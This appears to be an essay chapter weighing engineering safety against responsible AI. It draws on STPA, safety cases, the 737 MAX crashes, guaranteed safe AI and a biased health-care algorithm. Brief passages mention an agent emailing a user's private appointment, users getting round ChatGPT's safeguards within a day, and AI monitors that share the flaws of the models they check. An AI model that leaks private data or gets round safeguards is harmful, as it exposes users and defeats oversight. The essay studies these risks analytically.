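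*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reliable parts producing harm. An AI agent resolves clashes in a person's calendar with three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues discloses the appointment. Each tool worked and the clash was resolved, but the combination caused harm because nothing stopped private text from passing from the calendar into an email.

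The same agent shows how a system can be safe even if one part is unreliable. Suppose a separate program checks every email before it leaves and blocks any that contains data marked private. Even if the language model put private data in one email out of ten, none would get out as long as the data was marked correctly and the check worked. Safety still depends on reliability, but engineers now need it from a short program they can test thoroughly or prove correct, rather than from a language model that nobody can fully verify.

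Making a system safer sometimes makes it less reliable. A delivery robot that stops whenever its camera software can't identify an object with confidence will deliver fewer parcels on time, but it will also be less likely to hit pedestrians.

### From losses to limits

Older methods of safety analysis look for failures. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two. Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from each component and works forward to what happens if it fails. Neither suits the calendar agent well, since none of its tools failed.

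Leveson and John Thomas designed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which some person, organisation or machine should have kept the system within safe limits and did not. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out the steps and applies them to AI. For example, suppose a hospital buys an AI agent from a software company, and the agent can read patients' records and change their medication orders. Doctors prescribe, pharmacists review the orders, and nurses give the drugs.

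The analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that harm something a stakeholder values. Doshi and colleagues suggest asking what each group values and restating each answer as a loss. Patients value their health and privacy, so the losses include injury from a wrong dose and exposure of medical records. Pharmacists might add hours wasted on false alarms. When Rismani and colleagues analysed an alert for blood infections in premature babies, their list included damage to a physician's reputation as well as the babies' deaths.

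The analysts then derive hazards, which Leveson defines as states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. One example is a patient having an active order for a dose that is dangerous in her present condition. The order has not hurt her yet, and a nurse may still notice it. The patient's weak kidneys would not qualify as a hazard, because the hospital cannot eliminate them by changing the system's design.

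The third step is to draw the control structure, a diagram that places the controllers with the most authority at the top. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approves the agent for a stated use, orders a recall | Incident reports |
| Supplier | Updates the model, sets default limits | Error logs, complaints from hospitals |
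| Hospital managers | Choose the wards, set staffing and approval rules | Audits, reports of near misses |
| Doctors and pharmacists | Prescribe, approve or reverse the agent's changes | Alerts, patient records |
| Agent | Changes a dose, stops a drug | Laboratory results, current orders |
| Nurses | Give or withhold the drug | The order on the screen, the patient in the bed |

A component's position in the diagram can change depending on how it is used. Rismani and colleagues point out that if a hospital requires physicians to act on an alert, the alert controls the physicians, although its makers call it decision support. The same would happen to the pharmacists here if each had only ten seconds to review a change.

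With the diagram in hand, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which the agent's power to lower a dose illustrates for a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys:

- The agent does not lower the dose when the patient's kidneys are failing.
- It lowers the dose when her kidneys are fine and the drug is holding back an infection.
- It lowers the dose an hour after the nurse has given the full amount.
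- It keeps the dose low for days after her kidneys have recovered.

The analysts trace how each of these could arise. In the first case, the laboratory may have changed its units, causing the agent to misread the kidney test. The supplier may have updated the model overnight. The doctor may have assumed that the agent was monitoring kidney function, while the pharmacist assumed that the doctor was. Managers may have cut the time for reviews after a quiet first month. The regulator may know nothing of earlier near misses because hospitals only have to report injuries.

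Finally, the analysts turn these scenarios into constraints and assign someone to enforce each one. The order system must reject a dose outside the safe range for the patient's kidneys unless a pharmacist signs for it. The supplier must not change the model in use on a ward until the hospital has tested the new version. Managers must keep enough pharmacists on duty, and the regulator must collect reports of near misses. Better still, the hospital could remove the hazard by giving the agent no power over the most dangerous drugs.

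Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to enforce technical constraints. Their rules forbid some actions, require others, allow safe ones without asking the user, and refer doubtful ones to the user. They modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. This was a feasibility test on a small model, and the guarantee depends on correct labels, since the rules would allow the email if the calendar marked the clinic appointment as public.

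### Hazards that narrower analysis missed

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems: the infection alert then under development in the Netherlands, a Canadian project on automatic insulin dosing, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. In the first, they identified the hazard that a clinician misdiagnoses a baby after misreading an alert or trusting it too much. An audit of the alert's accuracy or fairness could report acceptable results and miss this hazard, because it arises from how the clinician interprets and relies on the alert.

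Other hazards came from how people organised the work. Model developers often use data that another group collected years before, with no way to ask that group questions. In the image-generator case, an analyst might not have time to review the data before launch, and developers might then set the safety filter badly. Rismani and colleagues also found a type of scenario that ordinary STPA rarely considers, in which an update, retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change.

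Engineers have begun to use language models to help with STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the same method to one such assistant, treating it as a system in its own right. The hazards included a model call that isn't logged, a report that is emailed while errors remain unresolved, and a deliberately altered system description that skews the analysis.

These findings list hazards that could occur, whether or not any has. Rismani and colleagues did not have a second team audit the same systems by narrower methods, so their claim about what such an audit would miss rests on argument. The argument is strong for the misread alert, because testing a model by itself does not involve a clinician. It is harder to say whether STPA finds most of the hazards that matter. One researcher did most of the analysis, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's values and assumptions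 affect the result.

### Target failure rates

STPA does not need probabilities, but much of safety engineering does. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that must act no more than about once a year, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
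| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose the hospital's agent would issue one lethal order a year if nothing stopped it, and the hospital will tolerate one such death in 500 years. The program that checks orders may then miss one in 500 lethal orders, which is level 2. If the hospital will tolerate only one death in 5,000 years, the program must meet level 3. The arithmetic is easy once someone has chosen the tolerable number of deaths. That choice may look different when many hospitals use the agent. If 1,000 hospitals each accept one death in 500 years, the agent will kill two patients a year on average.

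Aviation has a stricter target. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. According to European regulators' guidance, the calculation behind this figure starts from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators accepted this rate of system-caused accidents, one in ten million hours, as the limit for new designs. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion hours.

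Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing, because 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers calculate the rate from the design instead. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if even 1% of the failures have a cause that affects both computers, the rate rises to once in ten million hours, a thousand times higher. This matters for AI because developers often use one model to monitor another. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations.

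McDermid and colleagues contrast targets of at most one failure in a million operations with tests of AI models in which tens of percent of attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded. They doubt that the two rates can be compared without knowing how the model is used, since a breach could produce a rude poem or help someone attack a power station.

Leveson objects to estimating risk as a probability. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve wears out, but a design mistake has no such rate, so she considers the probabilities unknowable. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add that thresholds can make a risk look acceptable when an organisation has tolerated it to save money. They are referring to the rule, common in British safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". But even without numbers, someone has to judge which risks to accept. Doshi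 and colleagues' version of STPA includes a step for deciding which losses are important enough to address, and a hospital could eliminate all risk from its agent only by switching it off.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers usually write it, and a regulator may rely on it when deciding whether to approve the system. The hospital's case might begin with the claim that the agent is acceptably safe on adult wards. A claim about each hazard would support it, for example that no order outside the safe range reaches a nurse without a pharmacist's signature. Test results, a proof about the order system and records of pharmacists' workloads would support those claims. A critic can challenge a particular step in the argument, such as the assumption that a pharmacist who signs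 has read the order.

A claim that a system is "acceptably" safe needs an argument for what counts as acceptable. McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety case for AI that includes a separate part to justify the definition of "sufficiently safe". They place the case inside a larger ethical argument, where safety is one of several principles and the people affected, or a regulator on their behalf, must accept the trade-offs.

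Researchers have proposed four kinds of argument that the most capable models are safe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. McDermid and colleagues are most sceptical of the last argument because the adviser may have the same flaws as the model it judges.

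A developer arguing for its own product also has an incentive to overlook problems. One remedy is for a second team to write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator to read alongside the developer's argument. Kroll and colleagues support giving critics a formal role but doubt that this is enough. They cite experiments in which a person assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when the group knew that the dissent was an exercise. Sincere dissent can also fail. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but they lacked the power to stop the launch.

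### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how a technical fault can pass through every layer of control. Boeing gave the MAX engines of a different size and position from those on earlier 737s. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing therefore added software, called MCAS, to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with the older models. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS automatically pushed it down.

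Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* reports that in both cases, false data from a single sensor caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) were MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated nose-down commands.

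A part did fail, so this was not a case of perfect components combining badly. Traditional engineering has a rule that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. The rule did not help because Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", according to a 2019 report by American accident investigators. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, but Boeing had removed references to MCAS from the information it gave them.

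The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined how the aircraft was approved. Boeing had designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then adapted it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The rules for modified aircraft let Boeing and the FAA assess the changed parts without analysing every interaction across the whole aircraft. The reviewers found that both had followed those rules, but concluded that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". They recommended that future reviews count the pilots and maintenance crew as part of the aircraft system.

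Control was also weak at higher levels. The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to approve design changes on its behalf, and Insurance Journal (2019) reports that reviewers found signs of "undue pressures" from Boeing on these employees. The FAA also had too few specialists on the project. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing was cutting costs and protecting its schedule to compete with the Airbus A320neo.

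In STPA's terms, the pilots had a false picture of the aircraft, the regulator lacked feedback, and managers put pressure on the people who were supposed to constrain them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also concludes that no single failure or mistake explains the crashes. Democratic staff wrote that report, but the international reviewers, who had no partisan stake, found many of the same weaknesses. All the investigators knew about the crashes, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

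Two engineering measures, a second sensor and a limit on repeated commands, might well have saved both aircraft. The failures of management and oversight help to explain why nobody insisted on them.

### Is safety a property of the model?

AI developers put much of their safety effort into the model. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, hire experts to attack it, measure its abilities, and filter its inputs and outputs. This is a sensible place to start, because one model may be used in thousands of products and improving it can benefit all of them. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety and contrast it with the "downstream" analysis of a particular system in use. They would like to connect the two, so that the engineers of a ship or hospital can use a model's test results to work out which failures to expect.

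Leveson's followers think that people working upstream often mistake better performance for safety. Kroll and colleagues accept that robustness and good test results are necessary for responsible design, but they object that companies treat these results as proof of safety and so end up "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers and users. If safety lies in the model, any harm must come from a flaw that a developer left in it or from a user's misuse, and the explanation omits the executive who set the launch date. Dobbe cites a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry. The company stressed that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, but federal investigators found that the car's design had allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods.

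The charge fits cases like this one, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons, such as the danger of constant rushing and of cultures that suppress bad news, from organisations that suffered disasters. They do not compare these organisations with the many companies that rush and never have a disaster. Safety researchers also disagree about the remedy. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that extra controls make a complex system more complex and can cause new accidents. Leveson answers that controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it.

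The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about misuse with a different argument. In their March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email may only tell someone that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The harmful content is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They suspect that people still believe safety is a property of the model because the belief is convenient, as it would make a company liable only if its model broke a safety guarantee.

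Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. Sexual images of adults are harder to judge, because the model cannot verify whether the person shown has consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all such images, since the public loses little. This concession suggests a more useful test than the essay's title, which is that a safeguard in the model makes sense when refusing a whole class of requests does less harm than it prevents, even if most of the requests are innocent.

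A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Dangerous abilities are the best reason to put measures in the model. A model that can plan and carry out a cyberattack keeps that ability in every product built on it, and anyone who steals the model gets the ability without the developer's filters and monitoring. The original essay's argument was also stronger in 2024, when models mostly wrote text for people to use. An agent that carries out an attack itself has much more information about what it is doing than a model that writes one email.

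In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) argues that many proposals for regulating AI fail to confront the realities of creating powerful AI safely. One such reality may be that a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, before any hospital or airline uses it. Kroll and colleagues dismiss talk of risk "from AI" in itself as a distraction from real systems, but a laboratory that trains and tests a powerful model is also a real system, with managers, deadlines and controls that can fail. Their method could be applied there, and it would have to treat the model's abilities as central to the analysis.

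Both sides therefore need facts about the model. A developer can establish what a model can do and how often its safeguards fail. But the safety of the hospital's medication agent also depends on the order system, the pharmacists' workload and how the hospital responds to the first near miss.

### Governance inside the engineering

System safety already includes much of what the other approaches to responsible AI call governance. The hospital's diagram includes a regulator and a management team, and its constraints cover staffing and reporting as well as software. Dobbe calls the institutions around a system its "safety control structure" and says that engineers cannot identify hazards completely without them. Engineers who work this way consider both engineering and governance necessary for responsible AI.

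The engineering view, that safety is enough to make AI responsible, means different things depending on what "safe" describes. If "robust and safe" describes a model that passes its tests, the view is distinct from its rivals, and the 737 MAX is a warning against it. The view is much easier to believe if "safe" describes a whole organisation with working oversight, but only because that definition includes a large part of the rival view.

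System safety can show who could have prevented a harm, but it doesn't make that person answer for it. It also starts from a given list of losses. Kroll and colleagues want democratic discussion of that list, and they warn against confusing safety with "responsible use". Analysts also can't enforce the requirements they write. If an analyst writes that managers must keep enough pharmacists on duty and the managers refuse, only their board, a regulator or a court can make them.

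## Whether a robust and safe system can still be irresponsible

The best argument for the engineering view is that engineers can add any harm to the list of losses a system must avoid. They can write unfair rejection into the specification, along with invasion of privacy or refusing someone a loan without giving a reason. Suppose they include every harm that matters and show that the system meets the whole specification. A critic who still calls the system irresponsible has to say what is wrong with it. Any fault she names belongs in the specification, and it is hard to see what her complaint is if she can't name one.

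This is an argument for sufficiency. A bolder defender could also use it to argue for identity, by saying that responsible AI is simply AI that meets a complete specification.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of how engineers might show that an AI system is safe. They want developers of dangerous systems to provide a quantitative guarantee, because testers can always miss something. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

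The guarantee needs three components, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each by how much safety it would give.

| Component | What it does | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's outputs affect the world | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
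| Safety specification | Defines mathematically which effects are acceptable | None | A full encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Checks that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

For the hospital's medication agent, the world model would describe how a drug builds up in patients with different levels of kidney function, using a range of values where doctors are unsure. The specification might require that each order have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a toxic level. The agent proposes a dose together with a proof that the dose meets this limit. A simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to understand how the agent reached its proposal. If the proof is valid, the order goes through, and if not, a pharmacist takes over.

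The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. A plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the harms people worry about most. To prove a new virus harmless, a developer would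 have to simulate years of activity in a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Misinformation is hard even to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be cautious without being exact. To rule out infection, a developer could reject every sequence that encodes a protein that might let the virus into a human cell, though this would also block some useful gene therapies. In the comments on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests an even simpler rule, under which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the DNA machine makes nothing else. Both replies are good, but they make the guarantee feasible by narrowing what it covers. Omohundro's rule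 also leaves the board to decide which sequences are safe, which is the hardest question.

Ammann accepts that the approach will not solve every problem and does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She expects it to work better for electricity grids and supply chains. A critic who declined to co-author the original paper complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood settings when asked whether the idea is feasible, but advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

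Since then AI has made the verifier much easier to build, as Anthropic's proofs about software libraries showed. Dalrymple directs a programme that began in 2024 at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. ARIA (2025) then dropped its investment in specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools and focused on the tools themselves, because general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected.

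World models need more work. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review citing 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to make them safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. If engineers solved these problems too, they could guarantee whatever the specification requires. Whether robustness and safety were then enough to make the system responsible would depend on what people put in the specification.

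### Doing the wrong thing well

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire in the form of an audit. It describes a fictional company that turns old people into food. An algorithm searches social media for people with few friends, picks out those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them. The narrators set out to make the system fair, accountable and transparent, which were then the standard aims of research on ethical algorithms.

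The fairness check comes first and shows that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men for mulching, but only 11.2% of African-American cisgender women and under 4% of transgender and non-binary people in every racial group. The company collects data on 3,000 more people and retrains the algorithm, which then selects between 41% and 57% of every group. The figure for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the rates are more equal because the company mulches more people from the other groups. For accountability, people get ten seconds to object when the drone arrives, and their relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. For transparency, the drone gives each person a list of the variables behind the decision, and the company promises not to sue outside auditors.

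The joke's main target is ethical checklists, so it is at least as awkward for advocates of ethics codes and governance as for engineers. But it easily extends to engineering. The company could add that its drones never crash and that its cameras never mistake a man of 50 for a man of 70, but the project would be no better.

An engineer will answer that a machine for killing people isn't safe under any reasonable specification. That is true, so the mulching proposal refutes only the claim that passing a particular set of tests is enough to make a system responsible. An advocate of accountability will similarly answer that the company in the story hears its own appeals, which is weaker accountability than a court that could imprison its directors.

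Suppose a government bans a religion and puts cameras outside private houses to identify people who meet there to pray. The software works as its designers intended, recognises faces in rain and behind scarves, almost never picks out the wrong person, and endangers nobody's life, health or property. Using it is still plainly irresponsible, and every improvement in its reliability makes matters worse because more worshippers go to prison.

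Dalrymple and colleagues would not call this system safe, because they list mass surveillance among the risks of AI. They could write a specification that forbids it, but the government in this example owns the cameras and writes its own specification. A verifier would certify that the software meets the government's specification.

### When the target is wrong

A dependable system can do harm even when nobody has a bad purpose. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year. The tool gave each patient a risk score. It automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and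 prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. The tool predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker at the score that triggered automatic selection, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients.

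The gap arose because the developer had trained the tool to predict spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to possible reasons such as poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, and distrust of the health system. The developer had left race out of the data, but this did not help because the inequality was already in the spending figures. To estimate the effect of this inequality, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

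An engineer can fairly say that this was just bad engineering, because the tool was supposed to find people with complex health needs and used a poor proxy for those needs. Obermeyer and colleagues support this view with an experiment. They trained three new predictors in the same way on the same kind of data, and changed only the outcome each one predicted.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
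|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients and then worked with the researchers on a fix. Changing the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same scores.

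However, the tool had passed the tests that its industry used. The Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A robustness test would not have found the problem either, since the tool reliably did what its developer had trained it to do. The researchers found the bias by examining how sick the patients were.

Cost is also the wrong target only if the programme exists to help the sick. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice in one respect, because the programme was partly meant to save money. Engineers can work out which patients each target would select, but somebody has to decide whom the programme is for. The "bad engineering" reply does not apply to the cameras outside the prayer meetings, because that software measures exactly what the government wants to know.

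### The same model with two thresholds

People can agree on a system's purpose and on what it should predict, and still have to decide when to act on the prediction. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of a serious infection, and the model is well calibrated, so about 30% of patients with this score have one. Her doctors can treat her now or wait.

If they treat her and she has no infection, they have acted on a false alarm, also called a false positive. Its cost, C_FP, might include the side effects of needless antibiotics. If they wait and she is infected, they have missed a case, and this false negative has a cost of C_FN. For simplicity, suppose that right decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of infection, treating her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Treatment is the better choice when

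p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and the doctors should wait. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and they should treat her. With the harm of a false alarm set at 1, the expected harm is then 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 from waiting and 0.7 from treating her.

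Two hospitals can use the same model, with the same accuracy, calibration and robustness to noisy data, but set different thresholds for treatment. One would then send a patient home while the other would put her on a drip. Making the model more robust would not determine which threshold either hospital should use.

Evidence can narrow the disagreement. For every 1,000 patients with this score, treating them all means about 700 needless courses of antibiotics, and treating none means about 300 untreated infections. Clinical studies can estimate how often each leads to serious harm. A health economist could then convert those harms into years of healthy life lost. But choosing that unit is a moral decision, since it treats a year as equally valuable whoever loses it. Also, the hospital pays for the drugs and the bed after a false alarm, while the patient suffers most from a missed infection.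 A hospital that considered only its own budget would therefore set the threshold too high.

### The dilemma

Anyone who argues that robustness and safety are sufficient therefore has to choose between a narrow specification and a complete one. Engineers can often show that a system meets a narrow specification, which covers crashes, errors and injuries. But the cameras meet it too, and so does the care tool, whose mistakes looked like accurate predictions. Both systems fail a complete specification, as they should, but writing one requires answers that engineering did not supply, to questions such as whom a health programme is for, how bad a missed infection is, and what a government may do to a religious minority.

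Some critics think that nobody could write such a specification. The foreign-policy institute Chatham House calls ethical AI by narrow technical means "an illusory goal". It argues that people's ethical standards stop being ethical when translated into mathematics, because human judgement can deal with grey areas and a formula can't. This goes too far, since a speed limit is a number and still expresses a judgement about how many deaths to accept in exchange for faster travel. A better reason for doubt is that the things people want can conflict. Obermeyer and colleagues note that several common definitions of an unbiased algorithm cannot all be satisfied at once, so even a specification that covered only fairness would have to favour some definitions over others.

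The defender might accept all this and say that it doesn't matter who supplied the values. A bridge is an engineering achievement even though the engineers did not decide that the town needed one. Likewise, if society provides a good specification and engineers meet it, the engineers have made responsible AI.

The comparison is fair, and it supports the modest claim that engineers who meet a good specification have done their part. The claim that robustness and safety are enough to make a system responsible goes further, because it also has to cover the people who commissioned the bridge, chose its route and knocked down the houses in its way.

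Even with a complete specification, people still have duties once a system is in use. Suppose the hospital agent meets its limit of one toxic dose in 100,000 orders. A patient may still get a toxic dose while the agent performs as specified, and she can reasonably ask why it happened and who will pay for her treatment. The defender can add a duty to explain and compensate, but that duty falls on the hospital's managers, and a verifier that can prove facts about the agent's doses cannot prove that the managers will fulfill it.

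The cameras also refute the identity claim, since they are dependable and meet the usual engineering definition of safety but are not part of any responsible project. A defender could make the claim true by redefining "safe" to mean "acceptable in every way that matters", but nobody could then learn from it how to make a system responsible.

### Asking people what they value

Engineers can ask other people about values instead of making them up themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues include this in their definition of guaranteed safe AI, in which the specification encodes society's criteria for risk, ideally set "by collective deliberation".

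One method is to infer what people want from what they do. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most sources of data fit several different sets of preferences, however much data engineers collect. Nurses who ignore an infection alert at night may think it is usually wrong, or may be too busy to respond. A system that learned only from their behaviour could conclude that infections matter less at night.

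Surveys avoid some of this guesswork, but they have their own problems. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) updates the mulching satire. The company now surveys 32 communities on whom they would like to mulch, and trains a language model to match their answers. In the three communities for which it gives figures, the share of women, immigrants or dissidents that the model selects is within four percentage points of what the community wanted. But the company discards complaints as outliers and has an AI generate replacement answers. The model also has to select a fixed number of people, so the communities can influence who dies but not whether anyone does.

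Hong and colleagues argue that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if it still allows a system to do harm. They say in a footnote that not all work on aligning AI with human values is evil.

The survey in the satire is rigged; an honest one would keep the complaints and let people reject the whole idea. But even an honest survey could find that most people in a town want to persecute a minority, and a system that faithfully carried out their wishes would be oppressive. Protection for the minority has to come from something other than the survey, such as a bill of rights.

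Deliberation is more promising than polling because participants can hear from the people affected, change their minds, and reject the project. It is also a political process in which the organisers decide who takes part and whether rejection is an acceptable result, and they need to justify those decisions.

Engineers can improve the process. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two of them would lead to different decisions. A citizens' panel could learn a lot from seeing the actual patients who would be treated under one threshold and sent home under another. Ammann adds that people can read an explicit specification and object to a particular line in it. That is much harder when a developer has trained a model on general principles and nobody knows exactly how they affect its behaviour. So formal methods may well give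 the public more control over AI, provided the public is allowed to see and change the specification.

### Who decides which harms are significant

In the autumn of 2023, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, a researcher in human–data interaction, asked who decides what counts as safe AI. The British government was about to host the first AI Safety Summit and was hiring technical experts to evaluate the most advanced models. The summit aimed to stop people from using AI to cause "significant harm". In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Vallor and Luger ask which technical experts can judge what makes a harm to you significant. The summit also aimed to keep AI in line with "our values and intentions", and they ask whose values those are. It left out existing systems that officials considered low-risk, and they ask for whom the risk is low. They also ask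 whether readers would trade justice or civil liberty for safety.

They support their case with two examples of experts who defined safety too narrowly. Car designers developed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and women died in the resulting cars at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, were less accurate on darker skin. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they often failed to detect dangerously low oxygen in patients from some of the worst-affected groups.

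Defenders of technical work can answer that both products were unsafe, so neither shows that a safe system can be irresponsible. On this view, an oximeter that fails on dark skin is not robust, and the remedy is more thorough engineering, including testing on a wider range of people and reporting results for each group.

This answer is correct but incomplete, because before anyone could run those tests, someone had to think of women drivers and dark-skinned patients as people the product had to work for. Vallor and Luger propose including experts on human bodies, behaviour, law and ethics from the start, since these experts are more likely to notice who has been left out. Vallor and Luger don't want to replace the engineers, and they say that the government needs a great deal of technical expertise.

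Defenders can answer the question about significant harm more convincingly, because some harms are significant by almost anyone's standards. A government doesn't need a theory of justice to know that it should stop people from using AI to start a pandemic. Technical experts can work on such dangers while others argue about the harder cases, and making the experts wait would be reckless.

That justifies much of what the British government did in 2023, but it doesn't help decide how much money and attention the other harms should get. When the government later removed unfair bias from its AI institute's remit, it chose whose problems to work on, and no test of a model could have shown whether that was a good choice.

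## Whether engineering should come before ethics and law

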